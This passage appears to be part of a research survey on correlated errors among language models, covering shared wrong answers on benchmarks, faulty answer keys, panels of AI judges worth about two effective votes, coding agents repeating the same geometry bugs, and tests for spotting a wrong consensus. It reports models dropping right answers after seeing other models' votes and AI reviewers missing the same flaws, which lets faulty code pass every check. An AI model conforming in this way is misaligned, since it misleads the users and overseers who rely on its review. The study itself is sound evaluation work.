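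By these numbers, between 21% and 45% of a pair's agreed answers were wrong, depending on the pair. All four models were wrong on 6 of the 46 questions, so they all gave the same wrong answer on at most 13% of questions, and on fewer if they chose different wrong options on any of those six.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

A test builder can make the same panel look reliable or unreliable by choosing different questions. Suppose a panel gives 800 unanimous answers, of which 784 are right and 16 are wrong, an error rate of 2%. To make the test harder, the builder discards every question that another model can solve, which removes 95% of the questions the panel got right and 10% of those it got wrong. About 39 right answers and 14 wrong ones remain, so 27% of the unanimous answers are now wrong.

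If the builder of a test keeps only the questions that one member of the panel answered wrong, every unanimous answer to those questions is wrong. This would be true of any panel, however good, so the result wouldn't show how far to trust agreement in ordinary use.

Difficult questions have a similar effect even without this filtering. *Unanimously Wrong*, which sampled a single model eight times, found that 13% to 22% of unanimous answers were wrong on three medical tests, and 79% were wrong on the hardest test.

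Nananukul and Kejriwal made a broader comparison of twelve recent models from six developers, ranging from GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro to the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. All twelve were right on 1,448 of 3,076 medical questions and all twelve were wrong on 107. The models did not always choose the same wrong option, so the error rates below are upper limits.

| Test | All twelve right | All twelve wrong | Wrong, of unanimous answers |
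|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exam | 668 | 12 | at most 1.8% |
| MedBullets, practice cases for doctors | 99 | 5 | at most 4.8% |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 395 | 48 | at most 10.8% |
| PubMedQA, conclusions of published studies | 286 | 42 | at most 12.8% |
| All four | 1,448 | 107 | at most 6.9% |

The limit is about seven times as high on PubMedQA as on MedQA for the same panel. Difficulty can't explain the whole pattern. Every model found MedBullets harder than MedQA, and all twelve were right on only a third of its questions, but there were few that every model got wrong. PubMedQA questions are answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", so there are only two wrong answers and models are more likely to agree by accident. Some of its recorded answers are also open to dispute.

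### When the answer key is wrong

One PubMedQA question asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage everyday tasks, is enough on its own to judge outcomes after a stroke. The answer key lists yes, but all twelve models answered no. In cases like this, researchers have to consider that the models may be right.

All twelve models missed 107 questions, and at least eight of them chose the same answer on 94 of those. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit the answer keys. It classified the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed.

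Excluding the 65 disputed questions lowers the upper limit on wrong unanimous answers from 6.9% to 2.8%. But Claude Opus 5.5 is also a language model, so it could share the mistake it is supposed to detect. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not have clinicians settle the disputed questions, which they describe as needing review.

The same uncertainty affects MMLU, the test behind many measurements of correlated errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* shows a question about a state law that requires new candidates to collect five times as many signatures as others. None of the 71 models gave the answer in the key, and of the six models whose answers are shown, five chose the same alternative. A lawyer would have to judge whether the models share an error or the key is wrong.

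Some auditors choose questions for people to check by finding those where all the models give the same answer and the answer key gives a different one. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. Its creators had removed questions that models could answer without the image. On 134 questions (8.9%), every model whose answer the software could read chose the same option, but the key listed a different one.

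Degtiarev and colleagues treat the 134 conflicts as candidates for review because their models also shared ordinary errors. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling answers between questions. An earlier version of the audit software hid most of the unanimous conflicts because it sometimes filled in a model's answer from the answer key. Fixing this multiplied their number by eleven.

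Expert review can settle whether an answer is correct, which agreement among models can't do. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists at Yale and elsewhere examined 250 questions from four physics tests. GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 250 on every attempt, according to the tests' own grading.

| What the physicists found | Questions |
|---|---|
| The question or its answer key was faulty | 143 |
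| The model was right and the grader rejected its answer | 95 |
| The model was wrong | 12 |

In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the grader awarded no credit. The experts could see the model's answers while they judged the questions. This might have influenced them, but probably not enough to explain such a lopsided result.

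This audit covered repeated attempts by one model, so it doesn't measure agreement between models. It does show the risk of collecting only the questions that a strong model always fails. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, but the faulty questions stay in the test and make up more of the apparent failures. A study of unanimous errors on such a test may mostly be counting wrong answer keys.

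Wrong answer keys can also hide shared errors. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that developers of new tests copy questions from older ones along with their mistakes. One leading model for scoring responses agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because it had seen those keys in training. If every model on a panel had memorised the same wrong key, the test would mark their shared answer correct. Auditors who check only the questions that models fail would miss these cases, so they should also sample unanimous answers that match the key.

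### Full agreement compared with partial agreement

Claim (b) was that a unanimous answer is less likely to be right than a contested one. We can use Liu's published rates to calculate how often the panel's most common answer was right at each level of agreement.

| Test | All four agree | Three agree | Two or fewer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.5% | about 87% | about 50% |
| MATH-500 | 99.5% | 89% | 48% |
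| OlympiadBench | 92.5% | 78% | 34% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| GPQA | 77% | 64% | 22% |
| MMLU-Pro | 70% | 33% | 11% |

Unanimous answers were the most accurate on every test except AIME, where three-to-one answers were equally accurate. Even on MMLU-Pro, which has the highest unanimous error rate and the most doubtful grading, accuracy was less than half as high when one model dissented.

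Results were similar for code. Liu had the four models write programs for 164 tasks and counted the programs as agreeing if they produced the same outputs. When all four agreed, the program passed further tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they did not all agree.

Unanimous decisions were also more reliable than split ones in a study where models shared many more errors than chance would produce. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models each decided whether about 1,000 short answers met a fixed score. Given their separate error rates, all three would have been wrong on about 4 answers if their errors were independent, but they were all wrong on 89. They were unanimous on roughly 845 answers, so about 10.5% of their unanimous decisions were wrong. On the 155 answers that split them, the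 error counts imply that the majority was wrong 39% of the time. Claim (a), that shared errors weaken unanimity as evidence, is clearly true here, and claim (b) is clearly false.

The nearest thing to a counterexample comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and most choose wrongly. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had groups of models replay human discussions of the puzzle. On a version that kept the logic but changed the familiar setting, the groups agreed almost completely and were mostly wrong. Nearly every group agreed, whether it was right or wrong, so unanimity was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on this puzzle. The result does not show that the few groups that disagreed did better.

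None of these results shows that unanimous answers are less reliable than contested ones from the same panel on the same test. But unanimous answers on GPQA were right 77% of the time, less often than three-to-one answers on MATH-500, which were right 89% of the time. Someone who knew only how many models agreed would wrongly trust the GPQA answers more. This supports claim (c), that the meaning of unanimity depends on the kind of question.

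Within a single test, unanimous answers could still be wrong more often than contested ones on hard questions. Models agree more often on easy questions, so the unanimous answers in these tables do better partly because their questions are easier. A fairer comparison would use models outside the panel to sort the questions by difficulty, then compare unanimous and contested answers among the hard ones.

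## Agreement among AI judges and code reviewers

Many systems use one model to write an answer and another to judge it. If both models make the same error, the wrong answer passes review and reaches the user.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. A judge that approves every right answer and catches 90% of the mistakes approves 82 answers, of which 2 are wrong. Now suppose 10 of the 20 mistakes come from a misconception the judge shares. The judge approves all 10 of those and 1 of the other 10, so it approves 91 answers, of which 11 are wrong. The error rate among approved answers rises from 2.4% to 12%. Testing the judge on other kinds of mistakes would not reveal the problem, because it still catches 90% of those.

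### How a judge misjudges other models

Kim and colleagues measured how often models on two leaderboards gave the same wrong answers. They also used the models' answers to test how models perform as judges. On HELM, they chose each developer's most accurate model as a judge and marked every other model's answer right if it matched the judge's. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated models more accurate than itself.

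An invented example shows how both errors arise. The judge is right on 80 of 100 questions.

| Questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 77 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 3 |
| Only the other model right | 5 | 13 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 5 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 5 | 2 |
| **True score** | **60** | **90** |
| **Score from the judge** | **65** | **82** |

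The judge credits the weaker model for 10 mistakes they share and marks only 5 of its right answers wrong. It credits the stronger model for only 5 shared mistakes and marks 13 of its right answers wrong. A perfect model would score 80, so a developer relying on this judge could not tell how far a new model had surpassed the judge.

The overrating depends on shared errors. If the judge and the weaker model made their errors independently on four-option questions, and spread them evenly across the wrong options, they would match on about 51 questions, and the judge would underrate the model by 9 points. Such a judge would underrate any model that did better than guessing.

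The judges in this experiment did not read the other models' reasoning. A judge that reads it might notice a mistake it would otherwise have made itself, or the reasoning might persuade it to accept a mistake it would otherwise have avoided. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the bias for each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of these models now have successors.

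In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391.

Kohli converts this correlation into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the correlated panel. The calculation compares how much each group's average error varies from item to item.

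Score a judge's error as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and call its variance *v*. For simplicity, assume *v* is the same for every judge. The average error of *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. With nine correlated judges, the variance of the total is 9*v* from the judges themselves, plus 0.391*v* for each of the 72 ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by 9² gives the variance of the average:

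(9 + 72 × 0.391)*v* / 81 = (1 + 8 × 0.391)*v* / 9 = *v* / 2.18

For *k* judges with average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). The nine judges therefore provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes, and five would already provide 1.95. As *k* grows, the total approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so adding judges with the same average correlation could never bring it to three.

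Kohli repeated the analysis on three other tests. SNLI uses the same task as the main test, MNLI, with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to pick the more plausible of two hypotheses, and in RewardBench it is to pick the better of two chatbot responses.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority right | Best single judge | Majority if judges voted independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
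| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 points short of what independent voting would achieve. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every test, but a user would need labelled examples to identify it. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench.

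Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy on MNLI by only 0.2 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different families helped little, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same family. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

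### What unanimity meant on this panel

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had voted independently, only about 1 unanimous label in 5,000 would have been wrong, instead of 1 in 11.

| Vote | Items | Majority right | Expected from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | almost 100% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
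| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

The judges used all three labels on the remaining 111 items. Unanimous answers were still the most reliable, so this panel's results support claim (a), that shared errors weaken unanimity as evidence, and contradict claim (b), that unanimous answers are less likely to be right than contested ones.

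All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The judges all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 items and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The shared-error floor is therefore 2.9%.

The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs, so it does not determine this floor, but here it gives a good idea of how much to trust the panel. The nine judges were wrong on 32.5% of items on average. Two independent judges with that error rate, and with errors split evenly between the two wrong labels, would be wrong on about 10% of the items they agreed on. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

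### Difficulty and human opinion

The 94% prediction for MNLI already partly adjusts for item difficulty. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed, estimated each judge's error pattern within each group, and simulated independent votes. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. Using ten groups raised this to 13.5%.

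Kohli's control shows that the judges' shared errors do not come mainly from items that people find ambiguous. However, disagreement among people captures only one kind of difficulty. A sentence pair that is easy for people can still lead every model to the same wrong label. A finer measure of difficulty could explain much more of the overlap, as the dispute over null models showed.

The test also treats the most common human answer as the truth. If 45 people say "neither", 40 say "contradiction" and 15 say "implied", then nine judges who all answer "contradiction" count as unanimously wrong, although 40 people agree with them. Some of the judges' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of items that divided people most, and on 22 no label was chosen by half the people.

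Disputed labels can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80 people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth even less on RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, than on MNLI. The judges' errors also favored "contradiction". On 26 of the 51 items, the judges chose that label when most people chose another, though it was the human label for only 16.5% of all items.

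How the correct answer is chosen matters most when Kohli compares models with people. On MNLI, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 for the nine models. This test treats the most common human answer as correct, so if most people misread a sentence, models that read it correctly are marked wrong. People therefore can't share errors in the way models can, which makes them look more independent.

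### Diagnosing pupils' mistakes

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with trained experts. The models labelled excerpts from 100 mathematics tutoring sessions according to why the pupil had gone wrong. The options included a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, and too little evidence to tell. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts separately, then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

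| Comparison | Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) |
|---|---|
| Between two models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| Between a model and the final human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Between the two researchers, before discussion | 0.588 |

The models matched the human labels about as well as the two researchers had first matched each other. But someone who saw only the agreement between models would think the models' labels were more reliable than the researchers' own. A majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.568 with the human labels, slightly below that of the best single model.

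The models shared a tendency to diagnose a conceptual gap, which was their most common mistake whatever the human label was. People found too little evidence for a diagnosis in 21 excerpts, while each model did so in only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the recording lost the end of a pupil's answer after two correct steps of division, but all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

Cohn and colleagues deliberately chose excerpts that were hard to classify, so the models might agree with the human labels more often on ordinary ones. All the models received the same instructions and the same 17 worked examples, which may have contributed to their agreement. The most convincing sign of a shared error comes from the excerpts with missing evidence, where the models gave a diagnosis that the transcript could not support.

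### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same question long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The result should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

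Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Some students had made the same mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, but these students forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson blamed the mistake on a poor understanding of geometry and saw no ambiguity in the specification.

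Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures would predict, not that it was useless. They also noted that their result came from a single application. Some of the method's supporters disputed the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

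In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification. They used five coding tools running 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial cases.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
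| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases where at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |

The most common mistake was again in geometry. Two of the program's conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 2.

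The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding tools. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases. OpenAI's Codex was the only tool whose accepted programs never failed.

### How much voting still helps

Ron and colleagues also simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. They consider this strong evidence for using several agents.

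The averages overstate the benefit of voting for a typical program. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting is very good at removing one bad program, and the worst group of three failed on only 419 cases. But two programs outvote the third when they contain the same mistake.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. Twelve models, most of them older or smaller than those in the repeated experiment, wrote programs for 224 competition problems. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, Nogueira and colleagues measured how often a majority vote of five programs passed every remaining test. Average reliability rose from 88% for one program to 91% for five.

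They also compared this gain with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting captured 44% of the possible gain when the programs came from at least two models, but only 24% when they all came from one. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models was 97% reliable, slightly worse than its stronger member, GPT-OSS, which was 98% reliable alone.

Programs that failed different tests sometimes made the same mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Comparing which tests they failed would make the programs look more independent than they were.

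### Unanimous reviews that were wrong

AI reviewers can also agree on a wrong finding about existing code. In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), a security researcher describes a month of using AI agents to look for flaws in widely used software. Some agents proposed flaws, and others tried to disprove them.

While reviewing wolfSSL, an encryption library, three agents from one model family read the same specification and agreed on the wrong order for a sequence of bytes. A more capable agent from the same family, starting without the earlier discussion, caught the mistake. At least one model in the family therefore had the necessary knowledge, and a fresh start or a stronger model was enough to expose the error.

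In the second case, agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw in lcms2, a colour management library. They argued that triggering it would take an input of at least 174 MB, which an attacker could not plausibly deliver. Agarwal then had another agent look for ways the flaw could matter, and it found that a 4.8 KB input was enough. The flaw later received an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

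These two anecdotes from one person's project are not enough to support Agarwal's conclusion that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. Agarwal does not report how many unanimous reviews were right, so we cannot tell how often they were wrong. The cases do show that unanimous reviewers can accept a false finding or dismiss a real flaw.

### When every reviewer misses the same flaw

A company may use AI models to write, review and test code before release. A flaw that every model misses can pass every stage, and the records will show only approvals.

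Like two models answering the same questions, an author and a reviewer fail together more often than their average error rates suggest if both struggle with the same tasks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses the added risk as the covariance between the author's chance of introducing a flaw and the reviewer's chance of missing it. Suppose half of the tasks are routine and half are hard, and the two err independently on any given task:

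| | Routine | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author introduces a flaw | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Reviewer misses it | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Flaw escapes | 0.1% | 6.3% | 3.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 2%, and the covariance adds the other 1.2 points of the 3.2% escape rate. A second reviewer with the same miss rates would lower the escape rate to 1.1% if the two reviewers' misses were independent on tasks of equal difficulty, while multiplying the averages would give 0.4%. If the second reviewer missed exactly the same flaws as the first, the rate would stay at 3.2%.

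Average rates can also understate the danger, because attackers look for the flaws that reviewers miss. Once attackers find a kind of flaw that a widely used model overlooks, they can search for it in all the code that model has reviewed.

The evidence that models fail together when they write, defend and test software is still indirect, and Ghanem describes the claim as a hypothesis. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that none of the papers it reviewed had directly measured the failures that an AI author and an AI reviewer share. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, accepts that a reviewer from the same model family as the AI author may miss the flaws that family tends to produce, and recommends using models that specialise in security.

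Some recent results on individual reviewers are encouraging. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test called RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. A faulty design passes all 12 reviews only if every model misses it, so at most 3.5% of the faulty designs could have done so. But the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, so a rule that blocked a design whenever any reviewer objected would block many correct ones.

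## Telling a wrong consensus from a right one

If all eight members of a panel choose option B on two medical questions, and B is right for only one of them, any rule that uses only the votes must treat the two questions alike, because the votes are identical. Adding more models won't help if they also choose B. As Gun's covenant lemma showed, comparing answers can't reveal an error that all of them contain.

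Telling a wrong consensus from a right one requires information besides the votes. Researchers have tried using the models' confidence, their predictions of one another's answers, the reasons they give, their responses to new evidence or a changed prompt, and their internal activity.

Most of these studies grade a signal by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The share of errors a signal catches depends on how many right answers the user is willing to reject along with the wrong ones, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that the signal catches 70% of errors.

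### Five voting rules that did not help

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, questions with two possible answers. They drew 25 answers from each model, which gave them 125 votes per question. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events that happened after the models' training. They then compared five ways of choosing an answer:

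- Take the majority vote.
- Take the answer stated with the highest confidence.
- Weight each vote by the model's stated confidence.
- Weight each vote by how popular the model expects its answer to be.
- Take the "surprisingly popular" answer, a rule explained below.

None of the five rules consistently beat a single answer from one model, and on the forecasting questions they all did about as well as guessing. Stated confidence correlated almost as strongly with how many others would agree as with correctness. Weighting votes by confidence therefore tends to strengthen whichever answer is already popular, even when it is wrong.

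A scoring fault may explain some of the harm that voting seemed to do on the common-sense test, though. GPT-OSS-20B's individual answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. Both figures can be correct only if many votes were close, because on the questions where the majority was wrong, at least 39% of the answers must have been right on average. Close votes should often change when the model is sampled again, but when Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the amount of randomness, the majority answer on this test changed in only 1.5% of cases.

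### The surprisingly popular rule

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a method for finding the right answer when most people are wrong. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will vote. The method selects the answer that is more popular than the voters predicted.

The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't (the capital is Harrisburg), but many people think it is. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with these numbers:

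| Voters | Share | Answer | Predicted share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it is Philadelphia | 80% | Yes | 95% |
| Know it is Harrisburg | 20% | No | 80% |

The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". "No" actually gets 20% of the vote, so it is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly selects it.

This works because the informed minority knows the right answer and knows that most people will get it wrong. Suppose the minority instead expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and predicted only 10% of votes for "yes". The average prediction for "yes" would fall to 78%, below its actual share of 80%, so the rule would wrongly select "yes".

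MIT News reports that, with human voters, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote on topics such as state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices. But language models seem to lack the informed minority that the rule needs. On 35 expert-level questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the test's creators had kept questions that leading models failed. On the other tests, the opposite choice did no better than guessing.

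A more basic problem is that the rule can never reject a unanimous answer. If everyone votes yes, the actual share of yes votes is 100%, and no predicted share can be higher.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, are more optimistic about combining votes. They agree that the surprisingly popular rule suits language models badly, and prove that under their assumptions majority voting gives the right answer at least as large an average lead. But they report that two other methods beat majority voting. One reverses the logic of the surprisingly popular rule. The other weights each model by its accuracy *x*, using this formula for questions with *K* options:

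weight = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

With four options, models that are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time get weights of 3.30, 1.95 and 1.50. The best model outvotes either of the others alone, but the other two together outvote it by 3.45 to 3.30. Weights like these can improve decisions when models disagree, but they can't change the result when every model gives the same answer.

### Debate can spread a shared mistake

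Some systems let models see one another's answers and revise their own, in the hope of correcting mistakes. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested the effect of seeing votes without any arguments. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw that other models had chosen differently, and answered again. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched to the reverse after seeing three other models choose it.

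A change of answer is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful changes and allows helpful ones would have to detect whether the original answer was right. Hu's best signals for this had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89, depending on the model and the test. Hu estimates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to stop groups from settling on wrong answers.

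When models revised their answers in groups, the result depended heavily on whether most of the group started with the right answer. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right answer 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 made no difference. Groups that mixed different models were right 60% to 66% of the time, while their best member was right 71% to 77% of the time. The groups were small and mostly came from one model family, so a panel of strong models from several developers might do better.

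Full agreement after a debate may show only which answer was most common at the start. Anyone using agreement as evidence should record each model's answer before showing that model the others' answers.

Hu argues that new information helps more than filtering, and suggests searches, tools and outside checks, but Hu's experiments tested only a change in the panel. Models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other models all agreed on a wrong answer as when they were divided.

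### Comparing the reasons behind a unanimous answer

*Unanimously Wrong* tests new information more directly. It describes ProbeGuard, a system that decides when to withhold a unanimous answer to a medical question. In the main experiments, ProbeGuard checks eight samples from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so these experiments concern self-consistency rather than agreement between different models.

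| Test | Questions with eight matching answers | Wrong, of those |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level | 29% | 79.0% |

Samples from one model can easily agree on a wrong answer. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, eight independent samples will all give that answer 43% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) attributes nearly all the wrong agreement among samples from the open models tested to a stable preference for one answer to each question.

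If the eight answers differ, the underlying system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed points and asks the model again, for up to eight rounds. Later agreement was less reliable. On MedQA, the error rate rose from 13.4% when the answers agreed immediately to 58.2% when they agreed in the fourth round. The questions that took longer were probably harder, and the prompt for later rounds also pushed the model to be more certain. Even so, a log of how the votes changed can help identify a weak consensus.

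When all eight samples agree at once, there is no such history to examine, so ProbeGuard compares the reasons given for the answer. It takes the concluding sentences from each explanation and uses another language model to estimate whether each conclusion implies the others. Each of the 28 pairs gets a score in both directions, and ProbeGuard averages the lower score from each pair. A high average means the explanations support one another.

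The idea is that a model with real knowledge will keep citing the same mechanism, while a model with a misconception will give a new justification each time. The evidence for this is weak, since comparing the justifications gave an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the MMLU-Pro questions, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Samples that share a misconception can give the same reason as well as the same answer. In one of the study's cases, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke, and all eight samples gave *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause. All eight explanations relied on the usual causes of pneumonia caught outside hospital, and none took the hospital stay into account.

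### Searching for evidence against the answer

ProbeGuard's second check looks for evidence that the unanimous answer is wrong:

- The model writes two to four search queries designed to challenge the answer.
- The system retrieves up to eight passages from medical texts.
- The model answers the question eight more times with those passages in view. The prompt tells it to take the challenge seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.

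The consensus "flips" if the original answer no longer has a majority. In the pneumonia case, the model searched for common causes of pneumonia in hospitalised stroke patients. All eight new answers then named *Staphylococcus aureus*, the correct answer.

Across the three main tests, wrong consensus answers flipped 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, while right ones flipped 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. A model might change its answer just because someone questions it, so the study repeated the MedQA test with different documents and instructions.

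| Documents | Instruction | Wrong consensus flipped | Right consensus flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-evidence | Re-examine the answer | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Counter-evidence | Neutral | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Unrelated | Re-examine the answer | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| None | Re-examine the answer | 0% | 0% |

The instruction alone changed nothing, and unrelated documents changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that the passages' content caused the flips, and it supports Hu's claim that new information does something further discussion can't.

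### How many errors the flip test catches

The flip rates sound more useful than they are. On MedQA, the model gave 746 unanimous answers, of which 100 were wrong.

| | Flipped | Did not flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| Right answers | 27 | 619 | 646 |
| All unanimous answers | 41 | 705 | 746 |

The test catches 14 of the 100 errors. It also wrongly flags 27 right answers, about two for every error it catches, because right answers are so much more common. Of the 705 answers it doesn't flag, 12.2% are wrong, hardly better than the original 13.4%.

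Even at the best rates in the study's range, with 26.5% of wrong answers and 3.3% of right ones flipping, the test would still miss about 73 of the 100 errors, and 10.5% of the answers that did not flip would be wrong.

When an answer flips, the system should therefore send the question to a person. Replacing each original answer with the new one would lose 27 right answers and correct at most 14 wrong ones.

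The test probably misses so many errors because the same model writes the queries and judges the results. A model is unlikely to search for an exception that wasn't in its training data. A different model, or a person, might write better queries.

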